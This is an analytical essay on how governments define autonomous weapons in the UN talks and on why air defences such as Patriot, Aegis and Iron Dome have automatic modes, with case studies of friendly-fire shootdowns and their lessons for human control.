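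The group spent years debating whether "and" or "or" should join the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". In 2019 it agreed on identification, selection "or" engagement. Later drafts used "and", then "and/or". In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify" on the grounds that selecting includes it, but the verb returned in December in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Some delegations feared that "or" would cover homing missiles already in lawful use, since automating one function could be enough to make a weapon autonomous. Others objected to "and", which requires the weapon to perform all three functions itself, because a person who approved the machine's choices without judging them could then take a weapon out of the definition. For example, a battery in consent mode would fall outside it even if the operator approved ten rockets in ten seconds with little or no thought.

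Sari proposes returning to "select and engage" and treating selection as a long process that people begin and the machine may finish. People choose the category of target and write its description, and the weapon finds an object that matches. This is closer to how armies work than a list of three separate functions, but it does not remove the problem of people rubber-stamping the machine's choices, because someone still has to decide how much of the process a person must do.

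Under the first sentence of sub-paragraph (a), a weapon can be autonomous even if a person has determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence excludes a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that those people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the weapon chooses does not count. The Pentagon made nearly the same distinction in 2023.

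The line drawn in the UN talks in Geneva has the same weakness as the one drawn in Washington. Another UN transcript shows that in the debate of 31 August, Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. The tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive is an example of this problem. Brazil suggested tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", and Bangladesh argued that a "specific group" might let the weapon pick individual targets within a broader category. The chair's explanation largely addresses Bangladesh's concern, but it does not settle how long a human's selection of targets remains valid.

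The UN wording is broader than the Pentagon's in another respect. The chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, and that the group considered but did not adopt tests based on a system's designed purpose or primary function. A gun turret with an autonomous mode that its owner never uses would therefore seem to qualify. But the exclusion in sub-paragraph (a) depends on what people determine for a particular attack. If a drone can search for targets but its crew sends it against one tank they have picked, it appears to meet the capability test and also to fall within the exclusion. The chair said only that the sentences of the sub-paragraph should be read together.

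The new phrase "operating together" replaces the requirement in earlier drafts that components be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording, sensors and computers in a network might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could contribute to an attack, and governments might then have to review their legality. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. Software that only advises a headquarters, where people decide on each attack, is probably outside both versions, as SIPRI concluded from an earlier draft.

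Governments also attached their own interpretations to the report. Turkey joined the consensus but said it understood paragraph 25 to be descriptive and the report to create no new legal obligations. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It appealed because it moved attention from the machine to the person, so governments could discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what autonomy is. The phrase became popular partly because it could mean several things. Bangladesh says control should include determining the specific targets, a requirement the Harpy would fail. The ICRC puts more weight on whether people can predict and limit a weapon's effects, and a Harpy launched over empty desert might pass that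 test.

The United States prefers its own directive's word, "judgment", to "control". The UN drafts combine the two. The December 2025 version calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
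- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or neutralise itself

Engineers can test for these measures far more easily than for "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" control. But a drone that searches ten square kilometres for tanks, attacks at most once and disarms itself after 20 minutes could satisfy all three without a person approving the tank it hits. Turkey stated for the record that the wording on control and judgment does not require constant direct human control. States that want a person to choose each target would need a stricter text.

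### The talks in November 2026

A large group of states had wanted to start negotiating much earlier. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 countries, calling the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and saying they were ready to begin (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By September 2026 the group had grown to more than 70. These states thought the definition was good enough to start from, though they did not endorse every word of it, and it changed several times after Brazil spoke. Ireland later told the expert group that looking for a watertight definition before negotiations was futile.

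The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

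Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold supports a treaty and thinks that serious states must now pursue one elsewhere. The Swiss presidency called the result a "significant step forward", which overstates it, although the conference did keep the talks going. States could avoid a Russian or American veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join it, and for now every government can keep its own definition.

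### Five weapons under five definitions

The table applies five of these definitions to the same weapons. A question mark means the wording allows more than one answer or the classification is based on analogy.

| Weapon | ICRC | UN working definition, 2026 | Britain, 2018 view | France | China, 2018 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous (?) | Not autonomous | Partially autonomous (?) | Not autonomous |
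| Harpy anti-radar drone | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous (?) | Partially autonomous (?) | Not autonomous |
| Drone with image lock-on, target chosen by its pilot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous (?) | Not autonomous | Neither class (?) | Not autonomous |
| Drone that searches an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous (?) | Partially autonomous (?) | Not autonomous (?) |
| Naval mine | Autonomous | Not autonomous (?) | Not autonomous (?) | Neither class (?) | Not autonomous |

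The five schemes agree most closely on the drone with image lock-on, because its pilot chooses the target and the software only follows it. The UN classification is uncertain because the same drone might also be able to search for targets, and the French one because steering the last part of an attack might already count as autonomy in engagement.

The Harpy compares the radar signals it receives with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match. Sari counts this as target selection, since the drone finds an individual radar and confirms that it belongs to the target category. By Britain's reasoning about the Phalanx, the Harpy only detects what people told it to look for. A drone that searches with a camera and a trained neural network is harder to classify, because nobody wrote out its rules for recognising a tank, and Britain might have called that the drone's own reasoning. Both weapons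 stay within a target type and area set by a commander, which suggests the French partial class, but they may be unsupervised after launch. Neither has all five of China's characteristics unless it also learns new functions by itself. A maker could more plausibly build such learning into the camera drone, hence the question mark.

The ICRC counts naval mines as autonomous weapons, but almost no one else does. States in the expert group have regarded mines as outside the definition because a CCW protocol already regulates them, but that protocol expressly does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea. Sari gives another reason for excluding them, that a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between targets. That is true of a simple contact mine, but the American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War detected submarines by sound, filtered out surface ships and released a homing torpedo,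 which looks much more like selection. By China's list of criteria, an old contact mine is arguably closer to full autonomy than the Harpy because it may be both impossible to switch off and indiscriminate, though it does not qualify because it cannot learn.

The ship's gun is the most sensitive case because so many navies rely on it. In automatic mode it identifies, selects and engages targets, and a crew that watches without pressing stop has not intervened. It usually fires at missiles, which carry no people, but it can also hit crewed aircraft, and under the chair's understanding the deciding factor is what a weapon can do. This suggests that the gun is "autonomous" under the UN definition. Its classification remains uncertain because the December 2025 draft allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later, and several delegations want any new rules to exempt weapons already in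 lawful use. France has also described existing missile defences as automatic, which might place the gun below even France's partially autonomous class.

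## Why air defences have automatic modes

Air defences have automatic modes because some attacks leave a crew too little time to decide on each shot. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces American automation in this field to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. Hawley and colleagues describe another reason. Gun crews could fire at anything that threatened them, but guided missiles cost too much for that, so someone had to work out which battery should fire one or two missiles at which aircraft. Computers began to recommend these matches. As attacking missiles became faster, people had less time to accept or reject a recommendation.

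### The decision window of a ship

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The distance at which it comes into view, in kilometres, is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 27.6 kilometres.

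Suppose that the crew want to destroy the missile at least 8 kilometres away, that their interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, and that the radar needs 5 seconds to turn its first echoes into a reliable track. The time left for a decision is then:

decision window = (27.6 km − 8 km) ÷ missile speed − 5 s − 10 s

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers the 19.6 kilometres in 65 seconds. Tracking and the interceptor's flight take 15 seconds, which leaves about 50 seconds to decide. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the distance in 22 seconds, which leaves about 7. Tripling the speed therefore cuts the decision time to about a seventh, and at about 1,300 metres per second there is no time left to decide.

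The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Window at 300 m/s | Window at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 s | 7 s |
| Radar detects the missile only at 18.5 km | 20 s | None; 3 s too late |
| Missile flies at 3 m instead of 5 m | 44 s | 5 s |
| Radar is 30 m above the sea instead of 20 m | 64 s | 11 s |
| Track takes 1 s instead of 5 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Interception at 5 km, with a shorter interceptor flight | 64 s | 14 s |

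The time a ship has to respond depends mainly on the missile's speed and the range at which the ship detects it. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) as a possible limit for detecting sea-skimmers. A missile flying half a nautical mile per second would cover that distance in 20 seconds. Assuming that the ship will spot the missile at the geometric horizon is optimistic, since waves, nearby land and the missile's small size can all delay detection.

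Engineers can gain some seconds by improving a ship's sensors. Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) describes radar upgrades that cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. Ousborne also expected a new infrared sensor, in some conditions, to nearly double the range at which a ship could detect a small supersonic missile. Letting the missile come closer before intercepting it doubles the time available to respond to the faster missile, but debris may then hit the ship. Ousborne concluded that no single improvement would be enough, partly because anti-ship missiles were also improving.

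The crew may also want time to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses. If seeing the result takes two seconds, allowing for a second shot reduces the window for the slower missile from 50 seconds to about 34. The faster missile leaves no time for a second shot, so the crew would have to launch two interceptors at once.

### Several missiles at once

If four of the faster missiles arrive together, one person deciding on them in turn has less than two seconds for each. Attackers can plan such arrivals. Ousborne reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive almost simultaneously.

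The ship's equipment can also leave too little time to stop every missile. Many interceptors need a radar beam from the ship to light up the target, and a ship may have only a few beams. Suppose it has two, and each interceptor needs one for its full 10-second flight. To stop four of the faster missiles by 8 kilometres, the crew would have to launch the first pair of interceptors less than two seconds after the missiles crossed the horizon, before the radar had a track.

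Delay also leaves a ship time for fewer shots at each missile. If one interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying a missile, then *M* independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. The probability of stopping all *N* missiles in a raid is that figure to the power of *N*. If four missiles attack and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, the ship has a 41 per cent chance of stopping them all with one attempt per missile, 85 per cent with two and 97 per cent with three. If an operator hesitates too long for a third attempt, the risk of a hit rises from about 3 per cent to 15. Prengaman and colleagues conclude from the same equations that a ship typically needs three attempts per missile, which can include decoys as well as interceptors.

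Slow drones create a different problem because many can arrive at once. Defense One (2025) argues for automatic defences partly because American forces face ever larger swarms of them. A single drone flying at 50 metres per second, at the same height as the missile in the example, would leave more than six minutes to decide. If a hundred arrived together, one operator would have less than four seconds for each, but ten operators would have almost 40. More operators would be expensive, and they would need enough weapons to act on their decisions, but they would help. Against a single supersonic missile, more operators would not add to the seven seconds available.

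### The modes as designed

The Phalanx gun shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it can search for targets, evaluate them, fire and assess the result by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles, which would empty its magazine in about 21 seconds. If it opened fire at 2 kilometres, a missile travelling at 900 metres per second would reach the ship just over two seconds later.

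According to a Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the computer chooses the target and fires in automatic mode, though the operator can override it. In manual mode, the computer displays a "recommend fire" signal and the operator fires. Defense One's description of a gun that needs no human permission to fire therefore fits only the automatic mode.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to the ship's missiles. It can track more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew control its automatic functions through "doctrine statements", if-then rules about an object's position, course, speed, altitude and response to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. In the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) explains that crews write these rules before a deployment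 and should update them when the ship moves to another region. Once an object meets the criteria for a threat, Aegis can select a weapon and launch it without further human action.

In normal operation the Navy does not allow that. Crews use a switch with a physical key to disable the missile launchers until someone decides to fire. Combat system operators told Montgomery they do this because they regard a decision to kill as the commanding officer's responsibility, and because they do not fully trust the radar, which can show objects that aren't there and miss real ones.

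Prengaman and colleagues give an example of such a rule from the Ship Self-Defense System, which does a similar job on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. The rule authorises the automatic launch of two short-range missiles at any object that is flying at 500 knots or more and has failed a coded friend-or-foe check, even if its identity is still unknown. Officers can also choose how sensitive the response should be. On the "sensitive" setting, the system fires on less certain tracks than on "normal", so officers who choose it accept more false shots to get a faster response.

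Patriot's semi-automatic mode is a consent mode, and its automatic mode is a veto mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls asking one of the main contractor's engineers about the automatic mode's logic. The engineer said it had been adapted from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

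Safeguard was built for the first salvo of a nuclear war. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer did nearly everything else. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear battle at the edge of space, where people would tolerate very high risk. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace, where he thinks objects are much more likely to be misclassified or misidentified. But its automatic mode kept an all-or-nothing design, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement without taking over completely.

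The Army initially told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. According to Hawley, it was included because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot down ballistic missiles, and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley considers such engagements too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. The mode had been inherited from another anti-missile system and was again being used against missiles, but it could also operate when aircraft were nearby.

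Public accounts of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, describe a consent mode. The system's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* notes that the system can save interceptors by ignoring rockets heading for open ground. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports that, for each remaining rocket, the computer compares more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, suggests one and sends a request to the operator. Israel Today reports that a soldier always makes the final decision and presses the firing switch. Ynetnews describes officers who have only seconds to approve a launch.

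Operators may have many rockets to deal with in those seconds. CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards* reports as many as 130 in a single attack in 2021. If half of them threatened towns, and five batteries shared the work with 30 seconds each, an operator would have a little over two seconds per approval. The computer makes this workload possible by sorting the rockets, but if it mispredicts where one will land, that rocket could get through before anyone has considered shooting at it.

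### What a veto is worth in seven seconds

In laboratory tests, people typically press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. Drivers usually take between one and one and a half seconds to start braking for something unexpected. In both cases the signal and the right response are obvious, but an air defence operator must notice an object on a screen, work out whether it is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and then act. Prengaman and colleagues say a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds. This is a planning figure rather than an experimental result, but even half of it would be longer than the window for the faster missile.

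An operator who needs 15 seconds to decide would approve the launch eight seconds too late in consent mode, and in veto mode the interceptor would launch before the operator had decided whether to stop it. Hawley adds that people who have only been monitoring a system are slower to notice a problem and take control than people who have been operating it, so their veto may come in time to stop only the next shot.

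A veto is more useful if operators can abort an interceptor in flight, as Patriot operators can. In the ship example, this would extend the seven-second window by as much as 10 seconds, giving a person nearly 17 seconds to stop the attack. That is barely enough time for an operator who has doubts as soon as the track appears.

Engineers therefore try to limit mistakes before anyone switches the system on. For the Ship Self-Defense System, they specified an acceptable rate for each kind of false action. A false alert to the operators could occur once in 24 hours. An automatic Phalanx burst at a false target had to be ten times rarer than a mistaken recommendation to fire, and an automatic missile launch a hundred times rarer. The actual rate is classified. The software estimates how likely each track is to be false, updates the estimate with every radar detection or miss, and fires only when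 the track is reliable enough for the weapon being used.

This method works best against echoes from waves, weather and jamming. It gives much less protection to a real aircraft that the computer has mistaken for a missile, because a real aircraft produces an excellent track. Prengaman and colleagues call that error "very serious" and say that preventing it requires automatic identification, especially near coasts with dense traffic. Ousborne also expected ships to have less warning near coasts, since missiles can come from trucks and patrol boats nearby. Ships therefore often have the least time for a veto in the places where it would be most useful.

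### Delay in a remote control link

Operators who control a weapon from a distance lose further time to the link. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal needs at least 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down. A drone's operator therefore sees where the drone was about a quarter of a second ago, and a command takes as long again to reach it. Video compression and ground networks add to this, and the total can exceed a second. Satellites a few hundred kilometres up cut the travel time to a few thousandths of a second, although the network still adds some delay. Over a direct radio link of 10 kilometres, the travel time is negligible, and almost all the delay comes from the camera, video processing and screen. This delay is often a few hundredths of a second and sometimes a tenth or more.

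The delay makes steering especially difficult. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 0.05 seconds and 15 metres in half a second. An operator who sees it drifting left steers right, sees no change and steers further right, and the drone then overshoots. Operators can cope by making a small correction and waiting for the result, which works for a drone circling at high altitude but not for hitting a moving car. Because of the delay, the US Air Force long used crews near the runway to land its Predator and Reaper drones over a direct link, while crews in the United States flew most of the mission by satellite.

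The later the reason to abort an attack appears, the more link delay matters. Suppose a bystander comes into view three seconds before impact and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react. With a total link delay of 0.05 seconds, the abort command arrives 1.45 seconds before impact. With a delay of half a second, it arrives one second before impact, which may not be enough time for the weapon to turn away. With a delay of two seconds, it arrives half a second after impact.

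A half-second delay matters less for approving an interceptor launch, where it takes up about 7 per cent of the window for the faster missile and 1 per cent for the slower one. Air defence crews are also usually on the same ship or in the same battery as their weapons. Link delay therefore does little to explain why air defences have automatic modes. It is a better reason for letting a drone's own software steer the last part of an attack. Jamming is another reason to do so, because it can cut the link altogether.

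### The case for automatic modes

Hawley has warned since the early 1990s about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, but he still thinks some attacks, such as a saturation attack by many ballistic missiles, "clearly" require a high level of automation. Operators who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed, and so could supervisors who trusted the system too little and kept interfering. Hawley's support for automation carries more weight than a manufacturer's would, because he expects automation to fail in ways that crews handle badly. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defences against saturation attacks follows similar reasoning.

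Human control can also get a crew killed. In a fictional scenario by Montgomery, an American destroyer is near a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to require permission before it fires. Supersonic missiles appear and sink the ship before the crew can respond effectively. The time pressure is realistic. A missile at three times the speed of sound would give the crew in the earlier example about four seconds to decide. A captain who insists on approving each shot is in effect choosing not to use interceptors against such missiles.

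People do not necessarily make better decisions than software under this kind of pressure. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, blames cognitive overload among the crew for the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and thinks better automated data processing might have prevented it. Officers can also discuss an if-then rule for hours before a voyage, but they cannot discuss a decision for that long during an attack. Work notes that both Patriot and Aegis can switch quickly from automatic operation back to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

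This argument is strongest for a warship in open water, where a mistaken shot is unlikely to hit bystanders, as Defense One observes. It is weaker over land or near an air route. Writing good rules in advance also requires the officers to foresee what will be in the sky. A rule that was sensible during a missile raid may be dangerous an hour later, when the raid is over and friendly aircraft are returning.

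Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same time pressure. They argue that the speed and complexity of air defences have made human control meaningless in some situations, and that the further spread of autonomous functions is less desirable and less inevitable than people assume. They are right that nobody can deliberate over a shot in seven seconds, but a ban on automatic fire would give the crew no more time and would leave the ship undefended against the fastest missiles, or at least dependent on decoys. Their argument is stronger against using an automatic mode when a person has time to decide, or when the likely targets include aircraft carrying people.

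After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, the US Army restricted which targets crews could engage in automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes an Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. For ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, crews may choose either mode and typically use the automatic one. Time pressure alone cannot explain this division, since a fast cruise missile may also leave only seconds to decide. The Army accepts a greater risk from cruise missiles to reduce the risk to its own side's aircraft. The rule still relies on the computer to classify each object correctly, and Patriot had classified one of the two jets, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile.

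## What crews did with the automatic modes

American Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly jets, killing three airmen. In both friendly-fire cases, the computer reported a missile where there was none, and the crew on duty could have stopped the shot.

### A Tornado taken for a missile

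At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how a Patriot battery came to fire at it. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen under the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

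The battery sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without a working one. The battery was also short of information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term refers to the battery being on its own, not to its software. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

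Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, and adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first appearance of the track and the end of classification, but neither source explains the discrepancy. A well-trained crew could do a good deal in a minute, such as asking the neighbouring battery what it saw, but very little in ten seconds.

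It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests consent mode, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's habit of using the automatic mode. Either way, the crew went along with the computer. They had learned to do so from Patriot training, which taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the inquiry's words, and spent little time on recognising false alarms.

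### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile was fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode and could still pick targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this makeshift arrangement turned a mode in which crews could veto a launch into one in which they had to consent to it, a use the software's designers had not planned for.

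It failed about ten days later. Hawley describes the sequence:

1. A battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, and investigators later put it down to electromagnetic interference between radars.
2. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the battalion's command post, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement, not to start one.
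3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.
4. Near the expected target, the missile switched on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18, and hit it.

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The last human decision before the launch was therefore an order from someone who did not intend one. Commanders had earlier tightened the procedure without changing the mode. This was also a kind of drift, though towards more human control, and one ambiguous order was enough to undo that added control.

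The director could still have had the missile aborted in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the director should have done so on the available evidence, and recommended a reprimand from a general. Hawley considers this hindsight. The board knew that the missile was heading for a jet, but the crew thought they were shooting at a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts that they ever knew for certain what they had hit.

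The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, then barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission could, so the rule kept friendly aircraft safe largely by taking Patriot out of use. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

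### What the Army's psychologists found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A team that included Hawley spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching Patriot crews train. Hawley summed up their two main findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

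One was "undisciplined automation" during Patriot's development. Engineers automated every function they could without considering the effect on operators, who got the leftover tasks, mostly watching the computer and overruling it when it was wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call this a Catch-22. The Army installs the computer because it should do the job better than a person, then relies on a person to notice when the computer has done it badly.

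The other finding was "automation misuse" by the crews, who relied on the system far more than its record justified. The team put little of the blame on them. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Hawley recounts that engineers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and that warnings about it did not reach training courses or tactical procedures. Apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had strengthened trust in the system. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

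None of this surprised Hawley, who had warned the air defence community about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, to no effect. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's investigation read the paper and told him it had predicted everything that happened. That is impressive, but the account is Hawley's own, and the 1992 version was never published. The warning was also about kinds of error. Hawley readily admits that psychologists in his field are good at predicting those but very bad at predicting how often or when they will happen.

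Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". He writes that officials have been content to count "a warm body at the system's control station" as human control. His team set a higher standard, requiring the decision to fire or hold fire to come from conscious problem-solving. A crew that simply accepts the computer's recommendation would not meet it, even in consent mode. "De facto fully automated" is a harsh but fairly accurate description of the Tornado crew. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because the false track could not have caused a launch while the launchers were on standby, and the missile was released only because the tactical director was mistaken about the mode.

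### Weapon Safe and what stayed unfixed

The Army replaced the standby trick, which commanders had improvised to get a second look, with a software feature called Weapon Safe. An operator now had to consent explicitly to each engagement, so a crew could ready its launchers without firing them. The Armed Forces Journal article calls this a step back from fully automated engagements.

Weapon Safe fixes the fault that launched the missile at the F/A-18. It might not have saved the pilot, because a crew that believed a ballistic missile was coming could well have consented to the launch. It probably would not have saved the Tornado if, as the British account suggests, the crew that shot it down did consent.

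The Army also taught trainees that the system is not always right and how to query its classifications, and it rehearsed incidents like those of 2003. It tested a larger battalion command post, on the grounds that two people in a van could no longer run such engagements properly.

Crews kept making the same mistakes. In 2006, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. The request to release the software still contained the usual assurance that all was well, and mostly did not address the problems with operators and training.

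Training was the hardest part to change. Hawley's team showed a Patriot unit a different method, in which experts repeatedly coach operators through difficult cases. The results were good, and units were allowed to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method. Operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the personnel system usually moved them on sooner. In Hawley's account, courses were still not substantially longer in 2017, and the old errors still appeared in tests whenever events departed from the script.

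### The Vincennes, where people decided

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The captain and crew made the decision to fire. They had about four minutes to make it after the airliner appeared on radar, far longer than either estimate for the Tornado. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter.

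The official explanation for the misreading was that the crew expected an attack and fitted the evidence to that expectation. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) finds a confusing display a more convincing explanation. The display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, while fighting Iranian speedboats. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Operators may also have misread the aircraft's decreasing distance as its altitude.

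In another reconstruction, the computer played a larger part. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number to one that another American ship was using for it, then given the old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. If so, the crew's misreading of good data is only part of the explanation, because the computer, though its measurements were correct, had changed the track number without an alert.

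A crew that trusted the altitude on the screen would have had a good reason to hold fire, so automation bias, at least in its simple form, does not fit the *Vincennes* case. The case also does not show that people are worse than the computer, because Aegis did not have to decide on its own whether the aircraft was hostile, and nobody knows what it would have done with the same track in automatic mode.

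### Later friendly-fire cases

In December 2024, another US Navy cruiser with Aegis, the *Gettysburg*, made a mistake similar to that of the *Vincennes*. Its crew took two F/A-18s from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles and fired two missiles at them. One jet was destroyed, though both its aviators survived, and the other was narrowly missed. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the investigation found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". That wording attributes the launch to a person's decision but leaves open how much Aegis contributed to the mistaken identification.

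Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a quick series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Commanders realised what was happening too late to call "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. In a summary quoted by Seawaves, the Navy also blames a lack of integrated training. The launcher lock that Aegis crews use prevents an automatic launch against aircraft, but a captain who is sure that the aircraft are missiles can still order them shot down.

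The United States has lost at least four more fighters to apparent friendly fire in its war with Iran. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries. But The War Zone, a military news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Officials had not confirmed this when the reports appeared. If a fighter was responsible, the incident has little to do with the automatic modes of air defences.

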